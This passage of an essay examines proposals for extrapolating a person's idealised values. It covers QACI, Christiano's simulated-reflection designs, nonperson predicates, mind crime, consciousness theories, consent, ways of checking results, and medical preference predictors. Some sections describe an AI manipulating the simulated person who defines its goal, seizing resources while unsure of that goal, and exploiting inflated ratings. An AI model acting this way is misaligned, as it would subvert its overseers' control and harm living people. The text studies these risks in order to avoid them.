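The risk could rise if Fred's values support one another. For example, if he stops caring about honesty, he may more easily talk himself out of caring about strangers. But if some of his values are much more stable than others, he loses the fragile ones early and keeps the rest.

Fred can also notice that something has gone wrong. He might reread his old diaries, or ask a copy of himself from the first day what it thinks of him. If he has even a modest chance of recovering, as in the last row, the length of the reflection hardly matters. *Implementing our considered judgment* compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where the critical question is whether error correction removes more errors than it introduces. Christiano's intuition is that a careful person can remove errors faster than they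 arise.

I find this plausible for mistakes in reasoning, where Fred can keep checking against the same standard. I find it less convincing for changes in his values, because the standard may have changed too. If he has lost interest in what his younger self thought, he won't reread the diaries. He also shouldn't restore everything he has lost. He was supposed to lose his hatred of Steve, and the process would have achieved nothing if it had left all his values unchanged.

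Small errors in the model of Fred are worse in this respect, because he may have no way to detect them. If the simulation makes him slightly too suspicious of other people, the copy from the first day will be too suspicious as well.

If each of 1,000 calls in QACI had a separate 1% chance of finding the wrong place in the world, only 0.004% of chains would contain no such error. Leake therefore has the later calls reuse the location found at the start. This raises the share of chains without this error to 99%, but in the remaining 1% every call goes to the wrong place.

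### Arguments that persuade without being true

With a powerful computer, Fred can search through far more arguments than anyone meets in a lifetime. Suppose a false argument has a one in 10,000 chance of convincing him. If he meets 100 false arguments in ordinary life, the chance that any of them convinces him is about 1%. If his computer generates a million false arguments, about 100 will probably convince him. Even if the search also finds 50 sound arguments and he accepts them all, about two thirds of the arguments that convince him will be false.

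Christiano notes that a brute-force search may find an answer that is very persuasive without being accurate. Answers can also support each other circularly when a person consults copies of himself. In chess, where positions can repeat, one simulated Fred might conclude that White wins from position A because White wins from position B, while another concludes that White wins from B because White wins from A. These answers are consistent with each other, but the opposite answers would be too. Answers that stay the same on further reflection are therefore not necessarily true.

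In an extreme case, one answer might be a "virus" that leads anyone who reads it to give that same answer to whatever question they are working on. Christiano considers this unlikely, since Fred can answer some questions without consulting anything. He takes more seriously the weaker versions in which bad answers spread through a network of related questions. He proposes scrutinising every step in great detail or, if that fails, allowing only questions whose chains of dependence end.

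Notes passed from week to week could suffer from a similar problem, which Leake calls "memetic selection". Whatever the Freds choose to copy survives, and they may copy a mistake that is stated confidently more readily than a truth stated with hesitation. Leake's solution is to run many Freds in parallel, so that later ones can ignore any whose output makes no sense.

Using groups of three Freds protects well against accidents. If each Fred has an independent 1% chance of being hit by a truck, the chance of losing all three in a group is one in a million. It protects much less against bad arguments, because all three are the same man and, like the digital twins, will make many of the same errors. Giving them different evidence, or using different people, would help more.

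### When the person knows they are simulated

In QACI, Fred can easily work out that he is hypothetical. His file should be random, but the one he reads might begin "return a good scoring of actions". That phrase has 32 characters, or 256 bits at 8 bits each, so the chance of a random file beginning with it is 2^−256, or about 10^−77. He might suspect a prank, but once he has ruled that out, he can be almost certain that he exists only inside a calculation of what he would say.

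A character in Leake's dialogue worries that this discovery could drive the user mad. Another replies that some people understand the situation well enough to act sensibly, by using their answer to influence the real world, since that is where it matters.

But Fred could influence the real world for his own benefit. He might write a formula that rewards the AI for giving simulated people long and comfortable lives. In Christiano's original design, Fred has a reason never to submit an answer if doing so ends the simulation. Even a generous Fred might exaggerate some of his views to offset mistakes he expects the AI to make. His answer would then reflect what he thinks will work in his situation, so we couldn't simply read his preferences from it.

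*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a related problem. In one version, an algorithm learns to predict a person's answers by training on random questions. The person might flip 100,000 coins and find that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method. They may then infer that "something fishy" is going on, and nobody can test how they would behave in that situation.

Christiano's solution is to have the algorithm choose training questions that resemble the ones it will have to answer. The person answers about 1% of the questions, and the algorithm predicts their answers to the rest. A sensible question no longer reveals that the person is simulated, because the living person regularly receives them too. This could work for tasks that take a few days, but we can't regularly ask a living person to reflect for 300 years.

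### Could the AI influence the answer?

In Christiano's 2012 design, the process produces a single number, which the AI tries to maximise. Dai objected that the AI might therefore influence Fred to write a definition that is easy to satisfy.

The AI could influence Fred's answer without sending him a message. Fred has a powerful computer and a good reason to predict what the AI will do with his answer. If he makes that prediction, the AI's decisions affect it, and so affect what he writes. For example, the AI might commit itself to behaving badly under any demanding utility function, so that an undemanding one looks safest to Fred. Dai called this a "pretty strong argument" against the whole idea of indirect normativity.

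Vladimir Nesov replied that the AI can't control the process unless the process responds to it. He described this as the reverse of the usual problem of keeping an AI in a box, because Fred has to keep the AI out. The program should produce its result without taking any input, and Fred should not run this AI, or any other dangerous AI, inside his simulation.

Christiano partly agreed, but argued that once the people in the simulation became powerful enough, they would let the AI in, because this is how they would control it. Dai took him to mean that they could drop Nesov's rule once they knew enough theory to reason about the AI safely.

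Nesov's rule is sensible at first, but following it forever would be risky. If Fred refuses to think about what the AI would do with his utility function, he may write one with a disastrous loophole. He has to predict the AI well enough to find the loophole without letting the prediction influence him, and nobody has shown how he could do this.

QACI removes the more direct forms of influence. The opening question is fixed and every week takes place before the AI's launch, so the AI can't choose a question that manipulates Fred. But Leake also lets the Freds request enormous calculations and pass on the results, so they could still predict the AI and face the same problem.

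### An answer too remote to predict

All of these failures could occur even if the AI worked out Fred's answer correctly. Christiano later doubted that it could, partly because of Dai's criticism. An AI might be capable enough to gain a great deal of power but unable to reason well about such an abstract definition. It would have to predict how Fred, who has never existed, would think after centuries in an imaginary place.

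The AI would still have to act on some guess. It might conclude that whatever Fred eventually wants will require resources, and start taking them from living people. One commenter worried that it might use up the universe trying to compute the answer. Dai similarly asked how QACI would prevent an AI from making a catastrophic mistake when it doesn't yet fully understand its goal but is confident enough to act.

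Christiano also suggested that the AI might decide it is itself in a simulation, depending on its assumptions about which universes are likely. It might then base its conclusions on the motives of whoever is running the simulation. He expected a well-designed AI to avoid this, but thought the problem needed more work.

Christiano later proposed a different definition, based on people much more like those alive now. Fred would say which near-future version of himself he trusts to judge matters he doesn't yet understand, such as a Fred who has lived safely for another year with an AI protecting him. That Fred would choose another, and so on, through a series of gradually wiser people. The AI would need to predict people living in the real world, which it has to be good at anyway. Christiano also worried that the hypothetical people in his earlier design were so unlike real ones that they might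 reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

Ideally, nobody in the series could tell that they were simulated, so nobody would think they were responsible for defining the AI's goal. Dai doubted that this would work. After many steps, the series might reach someone in a very unlikely future, whom the AI has never needed to understand. To get that person's opinion about what Fred should do today, we would apparently also have to copy them and explain the situation, and the copy would then know it was in a simulation.

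Christiano answered that each person need only say what they want for their own future. If the AI finds that it cannot provide this, it can infer that it should have acted differently earlier and choose another path. He admitted that a strong form of this plan probably fails. A wiser Fred might realise that the AI made a serious mistake years before, but if he reports it, the AI may choose a path on which he never exists, so he has a reason to say that he is happy with how things turned out.

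## Would a sufficiently detailed model be a person?

If the model of Fred is detailed enough, it may be a person who lives through the centuries of simulated reflection. He might suffer, wrongly believe that he is the real Fred, and stop existing when the simulation ends.

A thing has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Bostrom applies this idea to minds in computers in *Superintelligence* (2014) and later work. His essay *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares a dog, which can feel pain, with a small pyramid of pebbles. Someone who kicks over your pyramid may wrong you but can't wrong the pebbles. A crude model of Fred is presumably like the pebbles, but a faithful copy of his brain might be more like the dog.

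Yudkowsky answered an early version of this worry in 2004 by saying that he can imagine people, at least approximately, without creating new people in his imagination. But he admitted that a ban on sentient simulations (ones that can feel) might limit how accurately an AI could predict an individual. The ban might also bias the results. For example, if it ruled out any detailed model of grief, a cruder model might underestimate how much a death in the family would change Ann. Averaging many runs wouldn't correct this error, because every run would share it.

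He also worried that the ban might stop the extrapolation from starting, or block particular questions. To find out what Ann would count as a sentient simulation after years of thought, we might have to simulate her thinking about it. But we can't know whether that is acceptable until we have her answer. He left this problem open and said to ask him again in a year.

### A test that must never clear a person

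Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* explains why an AI might create people by accident. Astronomers came to predict the planets well by simulating simplified versions of them moment by moment. An AI that tries to predict people as well as possible may also end up simulating them. The best model for predicting what Fred says about his feelings may need to contain whatever makes him say it. If asked, this model would say that it is Fred and that it has experiences, for much the same reason that Fred would say so.

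Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI applies to a program before running it. The test gives 0 if the program is definitely not a person and 1 otherwise. It may give 1 to any number of harmless programs, but it must satisfy

if M is a person, then test(M) = 1.

An AI could use several such tests and run any program that at least one of them clears. This would let it run more programs, but would also raise the risk of running one that is a person. If each of ten tests had an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets such programs through, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

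A test that classifies every program as a possible person is perfectly safe but useless, because it never clears a model for use. Yudkowsky said he had no better test. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that a useful test would have to clear models that predict people well, and that we can't approve whole classes of programs just because they look harmless. For example, simulations of gravity seem safe, but a sufficiently elaborate arrangement of simulated planets could work as a computer that runs a person.

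The AI's search for accurate models increases the risk that it will run a model that is a person. Suppose a test for whether a program is a person wrongly clears only one program in a billion. An AI searching for the most accurate model of Fred that passes the test will look among the programs most like Fred, where mistakes are most likely. The test itself could also do harm, because a thorough analysis of a program might involve running parts of it that are people.

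Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that a sharp line exists, since someone could take a person apart atom by atom without reaching a point at which that person suddenly stops being a person. A cautious test can work without an exact line, but its designers still need to know how small a degree of personhood matters.

### Mind crime

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. A summary of his book on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website gives the example of an AI that tortures or deletes conscious beings in a simulation. An AI could also commit mind crime without being cruel, as in an example from *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the same chapter of the book, where it simulates people to learn about human psychology and then destroys them.

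Modelling one person could create many victims. An AI that is unsure what a person is like may test many versions of them and discard those that fit the evidence badly. If the versions are themselves people, they "die when they are disproven", in Yudkowsky's words.

Extrapolation adds many more simulated people. We considered simulating a thousand Anns to see whether the order in which she learns the facts changes her conclusions. If each of them reflects for fifty years, they will live 50,000 years in total. Doing this for eight billion people would create eight trillion simulated people.

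Running the simulations faster wouldn't reduce the total amount of experience. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a computation produces the same amount of experience when it takes half the time, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much. Someone could reject the second claim for identical runs, but that objection wouldn't apply to the thousand Anns, whose lives would differ.

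A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argues that an AI would still be a success if it did this only while immature and stopped once it understood that doing so violated its values, because the benefits would far outweigh the harm. Arbital's reply to this kind of argument is that even a temporary phase could do more harm than all the tragedies in human history. A fast computer might finish simulating the eight trillion lives before anyone had worked out whether they mattered morally.

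### Does running the right program create experience?

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman take this view and conclude that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious.

The best-known objection, from the philosopher John Searle, is that a simulated hurricane doesn't make the computer wet, so we have no reason to think a simulated brain would make it conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) replies that this depends on the level of description at which consciousness arises. A simulated calculator really adds, because addition only requires following the right steps, whereas wetness depends on the physical material. Searle's objection works only if consciousness is like wetness, which is the point in dispute.

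Functionalists don't have to accept that every simulation is conscious either. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees that a film of a brain is not conscious. A film of Ann's brain would show the same activity whatever we did to a neuron on the screen. The paper requires the system itself to have the relevant causal organisation, so that its parts respond in the right ways when something changes them. The parts of an emulation good enough for extrapolation would have to respond in much the same way, because idealising Ann means intervening on her.

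The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends one form of the biological view, on which consciousness depends on properties of living things. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes a version on which systems built from computer chips will never be conscious. The paper instead proposes using biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter, which would bring the two sides closer together.

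Integrated information theory (IIT) measures consciousness by Φ, roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue that even a computer simulating every synapse would lack the brain's consciousness, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space around the computer. Under IIT, consciousness depends on the physical machine, which they suspect would divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ.

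| View | Faithful copy of Ann's brain on an ordinary computer | Language model playing Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | conscious | depends on how the model works inside, and not just on what it says |
| Biological | not conscious | not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | no consciousness like Ann's | no consciousness like Ann's |

Making a model accurate conflicts with keeping it non-sentient mainly if functionalism is true. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that count coins in the same way but differ in their internal causes and effects. More generally, it holds that a system whose signals only move forwards is unconscious but could do anything a conscious system does. For example, we could replace a circuit that sends its output back to itself a thousand times with a thousand copies in a row, each passing its output to the next.

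On this theory, "signals never loop back" would be a good nonperson predicate for physical circuits. But a test based on one theory of consciousness is safe only if that theory is right, and a functionalist could object that the thousand copies still carry out the same steps of thought.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a challenge to IIT from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked why the theory doesn't count ordinary computers as conscious, since it looks for the highest Φ among all the ways of dividing up and describing a system. Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT because they think an account of consciousness should help explain why we talk about it, and under IIT consciousness can vary independently of the abilities that make us talk about it.

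On all three views, a faithful emulation of Ann would say that it was conscious, because Ann would say so. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that if human judgement depended on special powers of carbon atoms, the extrapolation would fail early and harmlessly because its predictions would be wrong. But if carbon matters only for experience, the predictions could be perfect even though the emulation was not conscious, and we could not discover this from its errors or by asking it.

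Even a modest chance of consciousness matters. If we gave the thousand Anns a 20% chance of being conscious, their 50,000 years would contain an expected 10,000 years of experience.

### The character and the language model

A language model playing Ann is different because it can give her answers without working the way her brain does. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. If one is, its experiences needn't match what it writes. A model that writes a convincing account of Ann's grief might feel nothing, or something unrelated to grief.

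Some philosophers think the character a model plays could matter, as well as the model itself. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers the objection that such characters are illusions because successive replies may come from different models or from different pathways through one model. The paper argues that a character can still have a mind and remain psychologically continuous within a conversation. It leaves open whether characters are conscious, but suggests they might have some legal or social standing.

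*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are language models with added systems for observing, remembering and planning, have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. The paper also questions whether wellbeing requires consciousness. A digital twin that answers one survey question has little need for memory or planning, but a twin that spends a simulated year deciding what it values would need both. Adding these systems to make a twin more useful for extrapolation would therefore also strengthen its claim to moral status.

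*Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further and bases moral status on the higher capacities that are supposed to give human beings their dignity. Reflecting on one's own values is presumably one of these. On this view, a nonperson predicate that checked only for consciousness could wrongly classify the kind of being that extrapolation is meant to produce as a nonperson.

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns of the opposite risk, that granting moral status too freely could devalue human experience. If we refused to run any model that talks about its feelings, we would give up most digital twins on very weak evidence that they can be harmed. The case for caution is much stronger for a faithful emulation, which would reproduce the causes of Ann's feelings, not just her words.

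### Could we avoid running a person?

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to predict Ann's conclusions with a model that doesn't think as she does. The statistical methods that estimate informed votes do this, and nobody thinks they contain people. An efficient AI might likewise use probabilities for Ann's traits instead of simulating many exact versions of her. Arbital cautions that such a model could still be a person if it handles some parts of a mind abstractly and computes the rest in detail. Cruder models are safer, but so far they have been poor at predicting how individuals change their minds.

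Another possibility is to write down a full simulation of Ann and reason about it without running it, as mathematicians do when they estimate a number of primes too large to count. But for some calculations, such as the scrambling functions that websites use to protect passwords, nobody knows how to get the answer without working through the steps. There is probably a shortcut for predicting that Ann would refuse to be poisoned, but there may not be one for predicting her view of the reservoir after fifty years. A sufficiently detailed proof of what she would conclude might go through all her thoughts anyway.

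In the comments on Arbital's page, a commenter named Paul, apparently Paul Christiano, argues that the AI can avoid the worst cases with only a basic understanding of people. He says it would soon realise that Yudkowsky would object to a literal simulation of himself, and it could ask about doubtful cases or avoid them. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would need a very advanced understanding of his views to apply them to computer programs, and might create many people while acquiring that understanding.

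Christiano seems right about obvious cases, since language models can already discuss which simulations people would object to, apparently without building detailed copies of anyone. But the doubtful cases may include the most accurate models of Ann, and if the AI always avoids those models, its accuracy is again limited.

### Consent and decent conditions

If we can't rule out that the simulated Ann is a person, we could at least ask the real Ann for her consent first. Her agreement counts for something, since the copy will remember giving it. In a survey of biostasis practitioners, who work on preserving people for possible revival, one respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too (*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025)).

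This stops being reliable once the copy changes. After ten years of reflection, the simulated Ann may regret the decision, and the real Ann can't consent on her behalf. The survey also notes that some supporters of emulation regard each branch as a distinct person and its termination as a death. Choosing an especially willing person to copy doesn't solve this. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent can be engineered. They say we should try not to create minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

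We could let each Ann leave whenever she wants, but this may bias the result. Suppose 500 of the thousand Anns come to support the reservoir and 500 oppose it. The opponents find thinking about the flooded village distressing, so 60% of them leave early, compared with 20% of the supporters. That leaves 400 supporters and 200 opponents, so an even split looks like a two-to-one majority in favour. Recording each Ann's view when she leaves would help, although we wouldn't know what she would have thought later.

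Humane conditions would also have to include a body, or a substitute for one. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss whether a brain emulation could adapt to a generic simulated body or would need a close copy of the original. An unsuitable body might be unpleasant for Ann and make her a less accurate model.

The first emulations would probably be the worst off. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical emulation, Emma, made by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma plausibly has sensations and emotions, but in a disjointed stream. The volunteers agreed to the scans, but nobody could ask for Emma's consent. The paper also cites a real study in which researchers simulated brain networks to investigate Parkinson's disease and remarked that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike those on human subjects. That is true of a crude model. The same freedom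 to intervene makes emulations attractive for extrapolating a person's preferences, but intervening would be least acceptable on the most faithful emulations.

At the end of a run, we could store each Ann instead of deleting her, and perhaps restart her later in a better life. Being stored might be more like a long sleep than a death. But it wouldn't undo any suffering during the run, and a promise to restart eight trillion people would be hard to keep.

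Telling the simulated Ann that she is simulated could also make the model less accurate, because she may change her answers to influence what happens outside the simulation. If she isn't told, she may spend fifty years caring for a family she wrongly believes is real. We could ask the real Ann beforehand whether she would accept this deception, but the copy would be the one deceived.

### The privacy of the person modelled

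Even if the simulated Ann were not conscious, the real Ann could object to the model because it might show what she would say under pressure, what would persuade her, and what she hides from her friends. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI has to look inside Fred's mind to discover his hatred of Steve, and it would know about that hatred even if it never told Fred.

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that people wouldn't want a machine to predict them. He expects the process to find this out and respect it, but the process would find out by predicting them. For someone who objects to the prediction itself, the harm would already have happened. It would be better to ask Ann beforehand and accept a refusal, even if the AI expects that a wiser Ann would agree.

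Ann's consent would not cover everyone in the model. Her memories include other people's secrets, and the clause "had grown up farther together" requires modelling the people she would talk to. She can agree to reveal her own side of her marriage, but her husband may not want a copy of himself to spend fifty simulated years debating with her.

Limiting what leaves the computer would help. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector could examine private hardware, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories. An extrapolation could similarly output only Ann's preferences and erase everything it used to work them out. Yudkowsky would also keep the reasoning hidden, though for a different reason. He thinks people should develop their own philosophies instead of consulting their extrapolated selves.

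But erasing the model to protect the real Ann's privacy would destroy the simulated Ann. If the simulated Ann is a person, the two may want different things. The real Ann might ask us to delete every copy of her memories, while the simulated Ann, who has the same memories and fifty years of her own, might ask us to keep her running.

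## How could the result be checked, and what could it be used for?

When the simulated Ann and the real Ann disagree, either the simulation has gone wrong or the simulated Ann has learned something. We can't tell which by comparing her answer with a wiser Ann's, the way a forecaster compares a prediction with the next day's weather, because we will never have a wiser Ann to ask.

The real Ann's reaction to the result is some evidence of whether it is right, but how much depends on how far the result is from her present views. If she would reject 80% of wrong results but only 5% of right ones that are close to her present views, a rejection is 16 times as likely when such a result is wrong. But a real improvement in her values might also strike her as strange or offensive. If she would reject 60% of right results that are far from her views, and still 80% of wrong ones, a rejection is only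 1.3 times as likely when the result is wrong, so it is hardly any evidence. These figures are invented, and we couldn't measure the real ones without already knowing which results are right.

### What the available checks miss

The easiest check is to hide some of Ann's answers from the model and see whether it predicts them. This tests only the model of the present Ann, and only weakly. Wang and colleagues note that twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset predicted held-out answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, almost 88% of the rate at which people give the same answer when asked again. But, as we saw, we can learn little from such twins about which people differ from the average.

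We could also predict how Ann will change, seal the prediction, and wait. Before she has a child or takes a course in economics, the model might give a 70% chance that she will come to support higher taxes. About 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should come true, so this also tests whether the model reports the right amount of spread. It is a better check than held-out answers because it tests the model on real changes in Ann. But it works only for changes that happen while we wait, and it scores the model on what Ann comes to think, whether or not she has good reasons. If a divorce makes her bitter, a model that predicted the bitterness scores well, although Ann might not want that bitterness in her volition.

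Another check is to have separate teams build models of Ann and see whether the models agree. Suppose two models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions, and they are right 0.49/0.58 = 84% of the time when they agree. If they make all the same errors, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Language models trained on much the same text probably fall between these two cases.

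Disagreement between models is informative, but we can't use it to decide which model to believe. Sharadin, writing about models that predict patients' wishes, calls this the "multiple models" problem. There are many reasonable ways to model the same patient, the resulting predictions will vary, and doctors have no obvious principle for choosing between them.

Finally, we could explain the result to Ann and see whether she comes to agree. This can't work for long-distance results, which she wouldn't understand. At medium distance, an AI that can explain a true conclusion to Ann may also be able to talk her into a false one. We could measure this by having the AI argue for the opposite of its result on a random half of the questions, and telling Ann afterwards which ones were reversed. If she accepts 90% of the real results and 85% of the reversed ones, her agreement is very weak evidence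 that a result is correct.

### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Because the judge can only approve or reject the outcome, they can't write their own preferences into it. When the extrapolation concerns one person, that person is the obvious choice of judge.

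Yudkowsky has doubts about the idea, and asks "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would still have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that, so a judge from 1800 might have returned a 0 out of prejudice.

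The judge's power also stays small only if there is one attempt. If the programmers revise the procedure after each refusal, a judge who refuses nine outcomes and accepts the tenth has chosen one outcome out of ten. The final outcome would then reflect the judge's taste as well as the person's volition.

Yudkowsky's more general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. He would want to verify that an AI is significantly better than the programmers at checking an extrapolation before relying on it for that. One way to test this would be to deliberately damage a model of Ann, for example by weakening her grief for her father, and see whether the AI or the programmers find the fault first. The correct answer would be known because the fault was planted, but the test would only cover faults that someone had thought to plant.

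His remaining safeguards limit what the AI does with a result. As in the cheesecake example, distance and spread weaken a recommendation faster than a warning. He gives no formula, but if each step of distance left a recommendation with half its force and a warning with nine tenths, then after five steps the recommendation would have about 3% of its original force and the warning about 59%. If the result is too chaotic to use, the AI should fail visibly instead of guessing.

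Someone could try to get round the rule by rewording an instruction as a prohibition, since "don't leave the farms without water" may in practice be an instruction to build the reservoir. In Yudkowsky's version, the support needed depends on how much of the future a result rules out. If there are 100 possible plans for the valley, forbidding one leaves 99 and needs little support. Forbidding 99 leaves only one, so it should need as much support as an instruction.

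Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky decides that these rules describe a pleasant world to live in and might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. The rules' caution protects people from a bad extrapolation, but it would also make the programmers' mistakes harder to correct.

### Why the highest-rated option disappoints

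A fairly accurate model of Ann can still mislead an AI that always picks the option the model rates highest. Each rating is the option's true value to Ann plus an error. The highest-rated option is likely to be one with a large error in its favour, even if the errors average zero across all the options. This is called the optimizer's curse.

If 100 options are equally good and their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors, the top rating is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high. With a million options, it is almost 4.9 too high. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the figures for three options. If the three are equally good, the top rating is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. If each is one standard deviation better than the next, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of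 the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and they pick the best option 98% of the time. So this overestimation, the optimizer's curse, matters least when the options are clearly different, which may be another reason to expect reliable answers about things like being poisoned.

When the options are equally good, the AI overestimates the value of its choice but loses nothing by it. The damage comes when the model makes bigger errors about some options than others. Suppose 90 ordinary options each have a true value of 0, and the errors in the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. Another ten strange options each have a true value of −1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3 because nothing like them appears in Ann's data. On average, the highest-rated ordinary option will score about 1.2 and the highest-rated strange one about 3.6.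 An AI that picks the highest rating will choose a strange option more than nine times in ten, expecting a value of almost 4 and getting −1.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) discusses this effect, which Yudkowsky named "Goodhart's curse". The curse combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The paper adds that settling for a good-enough option doesn't avoid the problem, because an option is more likely to meet any threshold if its value is overestimated.

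Errors needn't be random, either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a restaurant whose measure of success includes the right things, since it rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. But the restaurant scores highest by serving as many meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction completely.

In theory, the AI can correct for the curse by moving each rating towards the average for options of that kind, and moving it further when the likely error is larger. If true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3, it should keep only

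1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

of the difference between the rating and the average. But to do this it has to know how large its errors are, and for results about an idealised Ann there is no answer key from which to learn that.

The restaurant paper suggests another approach, an AI called a quantilizer, which picks at random from highly rated options instead of looking for the best one. It might sample many actions a sensible person could take in the situation, then choose from the top-rated 10%. If one in 10,000 of the sampled actions is disastrous, then even if all the disastrous ones are in the top 10%, the chance of picking one is only one in 1,000. This limit on risk means giving up some benefit, and it depends on having a safe set of actions to sample from, which is easier for everyday decisions than for designing a future society.

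*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that we need to validate a measure under the selection pressure it will guide. We should therefore ask Ann about the options the AI ranks highest instead of asking her a random sample of questions. The AI would act on those top options, and their ratings are the most likely to be inflated.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often rely on a relative to decide as the patient would have. This is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice should be followed. Extrapolated volition relies on the same two parts, but it asks what an idealised version of the person would choose. Predicting what a patient would have chosen as they were should be easier.

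In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately relatives and other surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. Researchers asked people what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the studies relied on hypothetical scenarios because they couldn't use patients' wishes at the time they were incapacitated. The review covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers.

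Surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, their accuracy was 79% for the patient's current health but only 58% for scenarios involving dementia, and a single informal conversation about the patient's preferences didn't improve it. The surrogates had often known the patient for decades, but they did much worse when they had to imagine the patient greatly changed.

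Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey of treatment preferences to predict what a particular patient would want, based on the answers of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. Critics objected that this method ignores the patient's own reasons, even when the prediction is right. Some patients may also care how the decision is made, and prefer that their spouse decide even if an algorithm would be more accurate.

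*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide for them, and how sure they would be about both. The paper describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. The personalised model might predict that she would want this, even if most women her age would not.

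Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if the woman's emails show what she wanted, her family can read them, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. This argument seems too strong, since a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no one has time to read. Still, it is a good reason for the model to show the family the passages behind its prediction. Those passages may also be weaker evidence than they look. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an Italian ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish.

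Researchers have tested some early predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models predicted this better than the participants' partners did. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's treatment choices and had to predict 20 more. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to speak for them in five scenarios about resuscitation.

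| Predictor | Accuracy or agreement | What it had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates in the 2006 review | 68% | patients' answers about hypothetical scenarios |
| Starke and colleagues' best model | 70.6% | survey answers about resuscitation |
| GPT-4, tested by Cheng and colleagues | 70.5% | further choices by synthetic patients |
| Agent tested by Sim and colleagues | 86.7% | participants' own views in five scenarios |

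The last figure is much higher, but the sample was so small that one participant accounts for almost seven percentage points. The studies also used different questions, so we can't use the table to rank the methods. A surrogate who always guessed "no treatment" would score 68% if 68% of patients refused it. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones might do better.

None of these tests involved a patient who had actually lost the ability to decide. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient can't be asked unless they recover, by which time the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, recording their wishes shortly beforehand,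 and asking again if they recover.

Patients can also change their minds unpredictably. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients did so about end-of-life care. Even a model that perfectly predicts what Ann now thinks she would want with dementia could be wrong about what she will want when she has it.

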